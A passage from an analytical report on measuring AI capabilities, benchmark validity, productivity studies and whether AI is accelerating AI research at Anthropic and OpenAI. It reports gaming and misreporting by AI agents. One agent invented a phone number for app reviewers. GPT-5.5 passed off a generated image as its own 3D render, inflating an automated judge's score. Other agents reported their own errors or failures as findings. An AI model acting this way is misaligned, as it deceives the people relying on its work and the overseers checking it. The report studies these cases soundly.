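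METR's own results support this. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects time horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. The time a task takes people also isn't always a useful guide to how hard it is for AI. When METR tried the method on tasks that involve understanding videos, that time had little bearing on whether AI succeeded.

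The best reply is to drop the phrase "twice as capable" and make the narrower claim that equal steps on METR's chart have a meaning, at least for METR's tasks. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly from its passes and failures, using a model in which an equal step in ability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. After rescaling, these estimates almost coincided with the points on METR's original chart, so the steady climb is not just a result of using human hours as the unit. Their model still assumes that one number can describe a system's ability, which is easier to accept for a suite of software tasks than for cognitive work in general.

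Many policy decisions don't need a ratio. An official deciding whether a new model should face outside testing has to know whether it can do dangerous or important things that earlier models couldn't. A rising time horizon is a good reason to investigate, but the official then needs to look at the tasks themselves. In November, METR found that models were getting better quickly at long tasks with checkable answers but still could not design an evaluation that METR's staff would use. Anyone worried about AI taking over AI research would want to know both facts, and an average of the two would hide them.

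## Whether test scores predict useful work outside the test

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six AI models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none did them to the standard the institute expects of its staff. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's own capabilities index. An official who reads a rising score as a sign that AI will soon do people's jobs is assuming that the tests measure the ability to do those jobs (construct validity). The best way to check is to try AI on work that nobody designed as a test.

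### Why scores mislead in both directions

Benchmarks can overstate ability because their designers need tasks with exact instructions and answers that a program can mark. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, points out that AI companies can train models on exactly that kind of task. Some platforms that host benchmarks are also training platforms. A model can then become excellent at such tasks without improving as much at work that no program can mark. Automatic marking also misses a lot. On the coding benchmark SWE-bench, a solution counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, but the project's maintainers would reject many of those solutions.

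Benchmarks can also understate ability. Testers who run hundreds of tasks can put only limited resources into each one, and an agent may fail because it met a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots), not because the task was too hard. Short time limits and missing software can also lower scores. In the first trials of the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, agents had one hour for work that had taken people 29 hours on average, with little of the relevant software preinstalled.

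*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compared that index with two other benchmarks of paid digital work. The top scores on the three benchmarks were very far apart in February 2026.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Tasks that experts wrote for 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and law, with many irrelevant files to search | 2 hours | 30% |
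| Remote Labor Index | Real freelance projects, mostly visual | 29 hours | 4% |

The three scores gave different answers about how much paid computer work AI could do. This was partly because the tests covered different subject matter, and models were much weaker at images and video than at text. It was also partly because the designers set up and marked the tasks differently. None of the scores is a share of the economy, though their names may suggest it.

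### An agent publishes an app

An open-world evaluation avoids some of these problems by giving an agent a long, loosely specified job in the real world. Evaluators run only one or a few such jobs and read the logs closely instead of averaging scores. They may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability they are studying. Kapoor, Narayanan and 15 other researchers set up a project called CRUX to run these evaluations regularly. Its members come from universities, government, civil society and industry, and have different expectations about the future of AI.

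In the first trial, Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the programming than in the other steps, such as obtaining security certificates, publishing a privacy policy, filling in Apple's forms and getting through its review process. They spent about eight hours and $50 setting up the agent and did two dry runs. They also told the agent it was being evaluated, so that it would ask for help when appropriate. An agent that publishes an app has shown it can do so whether or not it knew about the test, though telling it would be a problem in a test of honesty.

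The agent wrote a breathing exercise app and submitted it to Apple in 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000, but only about $25 of that was for building and submitting the app. The agent spent nearly all the rest checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. Partway through, without being asked, it found a cheaper way to check and cut its running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

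People had to step in five times, but four of those were because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. The fifth was the agent's fault, because it couldn't find login details the team had already given it. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for the real one, and the team noticed this only when it later reviewed the logs. The finished app worked well apart from a sound switch that did nothing.

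Kapoor and colleagues told Apple about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers might soon submit thousands of apps this way. One success is useful evidence of that risk, because a spammer can afford to retry at $25 an attempt. A company considering using an agent to release its apps would want to know the success rate, which can't be determined from a single run. The run also didn't test how the agent handles criticism, because Apple's reviewers raised no objections.

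Such trials are also easy to misread unless someone says in advance what they are meant to test. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher had Claude write a compiler, a program that turns code into something a computer can run, for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, a huge piece of software, but users complained that it failed on "hello world", the tiny program beginners write first. The result was impressive as a test of whether agents can work productively for a long time, but much less so as a test of whether they produce usable software.

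### Work that clients paid for

The Remote Labor Index is somewhat less realistic, but it produces scores that people can compare. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed for real clients, including product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. The clients had paid an average of $600 per project. The AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects on which the judges find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

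When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or six of its 240 projects. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. In February, Brand and Burnham had thought this benchmark would probably take the longest of the three to saturate.

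Better testing conditions explain some of the early rise. By the time of the Fable 5 result, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised their drafts. The latest jump is probably due more to the model itself, because Anthropic lists only 17.9% for the previous version, Fable 5.1, and about 21% for the next best models.

The jump in success rate from 15.8% to 41.3% matters commercially because it lowers the cost of each acceptable result. The Center for AI Safety capped spending on Fable 5 at $150 a project. If a client paid the full cap for every attempt, each acceptable result would cost about $950 at the lower rate, well above the freelancers' average fee, and about $360 at the higher rate. These rough figures leave out the time it takes to find out which results are acceptable.

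That time could be considerable, because AI isn't yet good at checking this kind of work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that agreed with people about older models' overall success rate. But it scored newer models too highly, giving GPT-5.5 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 more than twice its human score. GPT-5.5 had submitted a polished picture of a bathroom from an image generator in place of a render of its own crude 3D model. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model in the right software, which takes skills that the agents lack.

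A model's METR time horizon for software is also a poor predictor of what share of freelance work it could do. On the index's projects, agents did no worse on work that had taken people longer. The models couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

Even a very high score wouldn't mean AI could replace these freelancers. The agent gets one complete brief and delivers once, whereas a freelancer often has to work out what the client wants over several drafts. Brand and Burnham expect that if models mastered such benchmarks, people would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

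### The last third of a task

Epoch AI's trial of models on its own tasks is closer to ordinary office work, where staff have to gather context and know what the organisation likes. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65% of the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation, because somebody would have had to reject or revise the work on every task.

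The missing third may also be the hardest part. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a major finding about those models. A manager who had to catch a mistake like that might save little time by delegating the experiment.

Hong and colleagues had already removed chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try. Epoch AI now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. If other employers also wait until models can do a task acceptably before automating it, the economic effect of AI may stay small while models improve from meeting 40% of a task's requirements to meeting 90%, and then grow quickly once they meet all of them.

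### Being right every time

Reliability is a large part of being useful outside a test. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Google researchers built from 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The best five of 18 models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to answer every variant in a group correctly on every try.

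The models could nearly always answer such a question correctly at least once, so they lacked consistency. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text. This fits a smaller experiment in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), in which staff laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models that spring were right about 40% of the time.

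These results don't measure the error rate in ordinary use, because the researchers kept a question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and the models had to answer in one go, without tools or a chance to check their work. But the difference between succeeding on a single try and succeeding consistently matters for any long job. If any mistake spoils a 20-step job, and mistakes are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish about 54% of jobs correctly, while one that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will finish about 90%. An improvement that looks trivial on a benchmark can therefore decide whether an agent is worth using. This calculation underestimates the success rate of agents that notice and fix their own mistakes, which the best ones increasingly do.

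### Whether AI makes programmers faster

An uplift study compares how people perform with and without AI help, which is closer to what an employer wants to know than how AI performs alone. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, but the programmers thought AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*).

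That result describes tools that are now several generations old, but it still shows that people can misjudge the direction of the effect as well as its size. Companies' surveys of how much time their staff save rely on the same kind of judgment.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. For programmers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, and the interval again included no effect. METR (2026) announced in February that it didn't trust these figures and would redesign the study.

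Some programmers had refused to take part rather than risk working without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, so the hours they recorded for each task were no longer reliable.

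Studies can underestimate how much time AI saves if participants hold back the tasks it helps with most. In an invented example, a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves 25% overall. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the researchers see only the other six, on which AI saves about 8%.

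METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger than its figures. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. It estimates a speed-up of about 20% under assumptions deliberately chosen to lean high, compared with about 6% in the data as a whole. This correction depends on guesses about work that nobody measured.

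The refusals are also some evidence that people value AI, and stronger evidence than survey answers, because refusing meant turning down paid work. They don't show how much faster AI makes people, since the programmers of early 2025 also liked tools that were slowing them down. The programmers who refused may simply find the work less tiring with AI. The broken trial doesn't support the claim that AI brings no benefit or that it brings an enormous one. It helps explain why the AI Futures Project had to choose among estimates of coding uplift from 1.04 to 4.

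METR has considered giving everyone the same tasks, paying more for shorter, more intensive experiments, or assigning each programmer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. The last option would stop people from picking tasks but would discourage even more of them from taking part. A comparison group will get harder to find as fewer people are willing to work without AI.

### More code, somewhat more software

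Economists can avoid this problem by using records of programmers' ordinary work. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied the activity of more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and data on their use of AI. They measured how activity changed after programmers started using an AI tool, compared with similar programmers. The number of commits, or saved changes to the code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, 140% once people added interactive agents, and 180% with agents that work on their own.

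Much less of this reached users. The same programmers started about 50% more projects and released about 30% more software, according to MIT Sloan. Quartz (2026) reports an even wider gap for the newest tools, with 741% more lines of code but 20% more releases. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use didn't rise.

This wasn't an experiment, so the figures may be somewhat off. Programmers may adopt a new tool just as they start a busy project, which would make the tool look more powerful than it is. Total use also tends to understate value, because people have limited time for apps, however good they are. The drop from 180% to 30% is harder to explain away, since both figures are for the same people.

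Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the steps that people still do, such as deciding what to build and reviewing the code. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, meaning that one is a poor replacement for the other. The standard formula for a constant elasticity σ shows what this implies. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* have equal weight (an assumption for the sake of illustration), output is

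*Y* = (½*A*^ρ + ½*H*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

With σ at 0.25, ρ is −3. If AI effort *A* and human effort *H* both start at 1 and *A* then rises by 180%, output rises by about 24%. Unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26% if human effort stayed the same. This limit would disappear if agents could also do the reviewing and planning, so an elasticity estimated from the tools of early 2026 may not hold for later ones.

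Agents were also still a small part of programming at the time. METR noted in February 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, wrote about 4% of commits on GitHub.

### What the gap means for the dispute

The software figures and the reliability results both fit Narayanan and Kapoor's theory of gradual adoption well. Kapoor and colleagues report that reliability has improved much more slowly than average accuracy.

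The rise in Remote Labor Index scores fits less well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that it can take decades to make a capable model reliable. The success rate went from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 13 months. They could fairly answer that they would expect the fewest obstacles in freelance projects with complete briefs, because the agent needs no unwritten knowledge of the client's organisation and a bad animation doesn't hurt anyone.

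The freelance results support the AI Futures Project's expectation that agents would become useful quickly. But the findings on programmers give reason to doubt that a large amount of AI-written code means faster progress. Besides writing code, an AI company has to decide what to build and check that it works, and the second CRUX study tests whether agents can do that kind of open-ended research.

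Two explanations of the gap make different predictions about how quickly employers will hand work over to AI. If Hong and colleagues are right, AI has had a modest economic effect mostly because its work isn't quite good enough, and employers will hand over each task soon after AI meets their standard. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the effect will stay gradual even after AI meets that standard, because organisations also have to adapt. Researchers could test this by picking tasks that AI already does to a professional standard and measuring how long ordinary employers take to hand them over. A delay of months would support Hong and colleagues' explanation, and a delay of many years would support Narayanan and Kapoor's. Epoch AI automated its basic charts almost at once, but it is a small institute that studies AI. Measurements from banks, hospitals and government offices would be much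 better evidence.

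## Whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress

The two camps disagree most sharply about what will happen as AI takes over developing better AI. The AI Futures Project's early dates depend on this making progress much faster. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have decades to adjust, but Narayanan has said that self-improving AI could be a discontinuity that would undermine their framework.

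Both camps accept that AI companies already use AI in their research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company is handing over a growing share of AI development to AI. No system can yet design its own successor unaided, and Anthropic doesn't consider it inevitable that one will. The camps disagree about how much AI speeds up research overall, and whether each gain makes the next one easier.

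### Four models of the feedback

Participants in the July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed. Toner and colleagues describe four of them.

In the explosion model, AI does more and more of the research, and each advance speeds up the next. A productivity boost of perhaps 20% grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster progress soon makes it possible to automate them too.

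The fizzle model starts the same way, but the extra research doesn't yield enough to keep the process going, and capabilities level off fairly early. The difference between the two models can be small. Suppose, for example, that a new generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each generation also needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the next three will take about 9, 7 and 5 months. If each needs three times as much work, they will take about 18, 27 and 40 months, even though AI is doing more and more of the research.

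The third model applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about speeding up one part of a process. If AI makes a share *f* of the work *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI makes 80 days of that work ten times faster. Those 80 days shrink to 8 but the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can't go more than 5 times faster.

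| Share of work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if that part goes 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

People who expect slow progress usually cite this law, but the last column also illustrates their opponents' argument, which is that the ceiling rises as AI does a larger share of the work. If that share goes from 80% to 99%, the ceiling rises from 5 to 100. So the two sides disagree about whether the last few tasks, such as devising whole new research programmes or running data centres, will remain hard to automate for long.

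In the expanding pie model, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. AI research may then go very fast, but people remain central to it.

A fast feedback loop inside AI companies might also take time to affect anything outside them. Toner and colleagues say this depends partly on sample efficiency, or how little data an AI system needs to learn a new task. It also depends on how far a field relies on trial and error, where each experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next. A system that learns quickly from little data could move from AI research to medicine or manufacturing almost at once, while a slower learner would leave governments some time to respond, provided they knew what was happening inside the companies.

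### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free access to its models.

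The data included scores for unreleased Anthropic models. METR didn't ask to try those models itself. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it learned when each one became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so it could place them on the same timeline as the public models.

METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that estimate is right, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it would have made in nearly two years at the old pace.

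The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about the relative difficulty of the benchmark tasks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Any index whose steps may not be equal has this weakness. It matters more here than for ranking models, because a claim about acceleration depends on the size of the steps.

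Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

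METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The benchmark estimate had progress running at 1.9 times its earlier rate, and 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI by itself would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. One researcher told METR that people now try ideas they would once have skipped because each took a day or two to program, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

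In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treats this as very loose evidence. If the estimate were correct, Amdahl's law would imply that employees' work had determined only about 45% of the pace of progress, with the rest determined by things like waiting for training runs. Anthropic would then be close to its ceiling, because even infinitely fast employees would raise the overall speed-up only from 1.7 to 1.8. If employees are only 3 times faster, their work determined about 62% of the pace and the ceiling is 2.6.

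METR's findings don't support such a low ceiling. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the assessment's most important claim for anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

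Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and where they mattered. It warned that readers would have to rely on METR's judgement more than METR would like. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check.

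The company's reason is plausible, since a report on the dangers of faster AI research shouldn't teach competitors how to speed it up. But the redactions are a problem for outsiders, who can examine the benchmark estimate that progress sped up but much less of the evidence that AI was the cause. METR also notes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled whether AI was responsible.

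### Whether something else explains the speed-up

In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) after METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation. The best scores on Epoch AI's index also began to rise about twice as fast in 2024. That acceleration came from OpenAI, which had just started training models at scale to reason before answering. Anthropic's scores didn't begin to rise about twice as fast until late 2025, so each company has sped up once. Nobody credited AI agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough, so nostalgebraist asks why agents should get the credit for Anthropic's.

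This explanation would also help account for METR's lower figure for all developers, since the earlier period in that comparison already includes OpenAI's faster progress. It is a serious alternative to METR's reading of the public data. METR could reply that, unlike nostalgebraist, it interviewed staff and saw internal records, but others can't judge how strong that reply is because of the redactions.

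If a new training method caused the acceleration, the rate of progress should rise once and then stay roughly steady until somebody finds another method, whereas if AI is causing it, the rate should keep rising as the models improve. Scores from 2027 will therefore do more to distinguish the two explanations than another analysis of the scores from 2026.

### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic has also tried to measure automation directly. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude, under human supervision, led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate uses ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect judging how much of the work it had led.

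A rise in the share of research that AI leads doesn't translate directly into faster progress. If Claude had led 26% of the work and finished it instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace, research would have sped up by a factor of at most 1.35, by Amdahl's law. If METR's figure of about 1.7 is right, AI must also be helping a good deal with the work that people still lead.

The growth of this share has nevertheless persuaded some people that full automation is near. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and perhaps does nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the curve used. A straight line from February through August 2026 reaches about 51% in February 2027 and 100% a year later. An S-shaped curve,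 in which the odds keep multiplying at the same rate, reaches about 92% in February 2027. Both curves assume that the remaining research is no harder to automate than the part Claude already leads, and the two camps disagree about that assumption.

Asking employees is an alternative, but their answers are hard to interpret. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, carried very little risk from automated research, but mostly because of other evidence. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

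Code is easier to count. Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to estimate how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers from how much more code they produce, though others at METR dispute the assumptions. The reasoning uses Amdahl's law in reverse. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, such as deciding what to test. Even with instant coding, they could only double their output. If their output more than doubles, either the other work has got faster too, or they are writing code they wouldn't previously have thought worth writing. Only in the first case would research as a whole have sped up as much as the code count suggests. One reader commented that people can now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before.

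### OpenAI's record of training loss

In November 2026, OpenAI released a different kind of data, figures for pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that publishing the figures would show competitors more clearly where the company stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

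OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast.

This looks like a much larger acceleration than Anthropic's, but it too has a fairly ordinary possible explanation. The pseudonymous *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem, applied the accumulated research all at once and used computing power it had not yet exploited. An OpenAI executive had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. This would explain a sudden drop in loss without any help from AI, and gw thinks METR should have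 treated it as the default explanation. However, two years of backlog at the old rate would account for only about 0.044 of the drop, so gw's explanation also requires the old rate to have been unusually slow. It may have been, since it includes the years when scaling wasn't working.

Loss also measures only part of a model's ability, because it leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* while publishing Anthropic's loss curve. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

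The measures also conflict for 2026, when OpenAI's loss broke sharply from its earlier trend but its scores on two capability indexes didn't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that this gap arises because models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. Until somebody tests it, a sevenfold acceleration in loss is weak evidence that the finished models are improving much faster than before.

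### Agents attempt two unpublished papers

Benchmarks of AI research mostly ask an agent to improve a number that a program can check. In the second CRUX study, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could also handle a research question with no such number. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. Researchers who wrote those papers then graded the agents' work as if reviewing it for the conference.

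Kirgis and colleagues chose this method over ordinary anonymous review partly because anonymous review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and report only those accepted.

One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables no longer resembles the data it was trained on. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access.

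The graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and fixing rented machines that kept crashing, though most of the collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' reading of the literature impressed the graders, who also found that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the ones the human authors had started with.

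The agents then gave up on those hypotheses too easily. They tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and presented the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents repeatedly had other AI systems review their drafts, and their own reviewer rejected every version, but they responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

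A repeat of one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same way. Two papers are still a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, but their grades were so low that bias probably doesn't explain the rejections. It is harder to say how long the result will hold, because AI companies have since released stronger models.

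The study also doesn't show how much AI progress depends on this kind of research. If companies advance mainly by improving numbers that a program can check, agents could speed them up a great deal without writing a good paper. Companies might also be able to improve agents by training them on AI reviews, since the AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human graders later found. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as reliable.

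### A ladder of abilities

CSET's workshop proposed tracking how difficult the research tasks are that AI can do. Toner and colleagues list four levels of task, in rough order of difficulty, and the second CRUX study gives some idea of which level Opus 4.8 had reached.

| Rung | Typical work | How the CRUX agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Writing and debugging code, managing computers | Did nearly everything without help |
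| Experiments | Gathering data, running tests, analysing results | Ran hundreds, but many were too small to support the conclusions |
| Ideas | Proposing experiments, seeing what results mean | Proposed sensible ideas, then misjudged the evidence |
| Strategy | Setting direction and priorities | Left over half their model budget unspent, and rarely changed course |

The time AI takes to move from one level of research task to the next may help people estimate when it will reach the highest level. But progress on the early levels may not be a good guide to progress on the later ones, and Toner and colleagues warn that evidence about the highest levels may not appear until shortly before full automation. In January, they knew of no benchmarks for ideas or strategy. By September, METR (2026) was testing Claude Mythos 5.1 on a task that involved open-ended research and a written report, although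 it based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic.

Workshop participants also wanted to know what happens inside AI companies. A company that lays off junior engineers while hiring research scientists may expect to automate engineering soon. A company that keeps its best model internal for longer may be finding it more useful for research. Unlike benchmarks, these signs reflect real use, but they tend to appear late, and companies can choose which ones to publish.

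*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for companies, governments and outside researchers to track. Some measure how much research AI does, such as how researchers use their time and the split of spending between people and computing. Others compare progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, since automation would be much less worrying if it sped up both equally.

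A third group of metrics concerns what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow the gap by giving researchers more time to check work, or widen it by producing more work than they can check. The metrics are easier to interpret together. If AI makes more high-stakes decisions and people also find more defects in its work, that is more alarming than either change alone.

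*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that nobody has said what value of such a metric would mean that automation has gone too far. The paper adds that Anthropic's published figures don't show whether its staff still understand the research. A government could use Chan and colleagues' metrics to see that automation is advancing, but it would still have to decide what level of automation is cause for concern.

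### Whether evidence can change anyone's mind

Toner and colleagues doubted that new data would settle the dispute, because each side's assumptions let it explain away unexpected results. If AI is bad at using a mouse and keyboard, skeptics of an explosion in AI progress see a basic limit, while those who expect one blame poor software that somebody will soon fix. If AI automates more tasks, those who expect an explosion see its start, while skeptics say those were the easy tasks.

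The evidence from 2026 partly supports this. People who expect slow progress can reply that METR measured well-specified tasks and that Anthropic was only catching up with OpenAI. People who expect fast progress can reply that CRUX tested models that were soon out of date, on a kind of research that AI companies may not need much. The dispute is hard to settle because all four replies are reasonable.

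Some people did change their minds. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration either. Mowshowitz had expected it, so he updated only a little. The AI Futures Project brought its dates forward. But these people already took an explosion seriously and mostly revised how soon it might come. A committed sceptic had less reason to change their mind over METR's figures, because a doubling of pace on well-specified tasks is compatible with all four of CSET's models.

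The models differ more in what they imply for the next few years.

| Model | Pace of AI progress | Work left for human researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Keeps rising with each generation | Shrinks towards nothing |
| Fizzle | Levels off or falls, although AI does more of the research | Shrinks, with less and less to show for it |
| Amdahl's law | Rises towards a ceiling | The same hard tasks, which take up most of the time |
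| Expanding pie | May rise a great deal | Keeps moving to new kinds of task |

If progress at several companies reached four or five times its old pace, that would be hard to reconcile with a fizzle or a low ceiling. It would not rule out an expanding pie, so observers would also need to know what the human researchers were doing. If AI led most of the research and the pace stayed at about twice the old rate for two years, that would be strong evidence against an explosion.

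Outsiders could not apply either test with public data alone. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress. The scores of unreleased models made that interpretation much harder to defend. To tell the four models apart, an independent evaluator would have to repeat METR's exercise regularly, at more than one company, and publish more of the evidence.

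## What capability tests can show about danger

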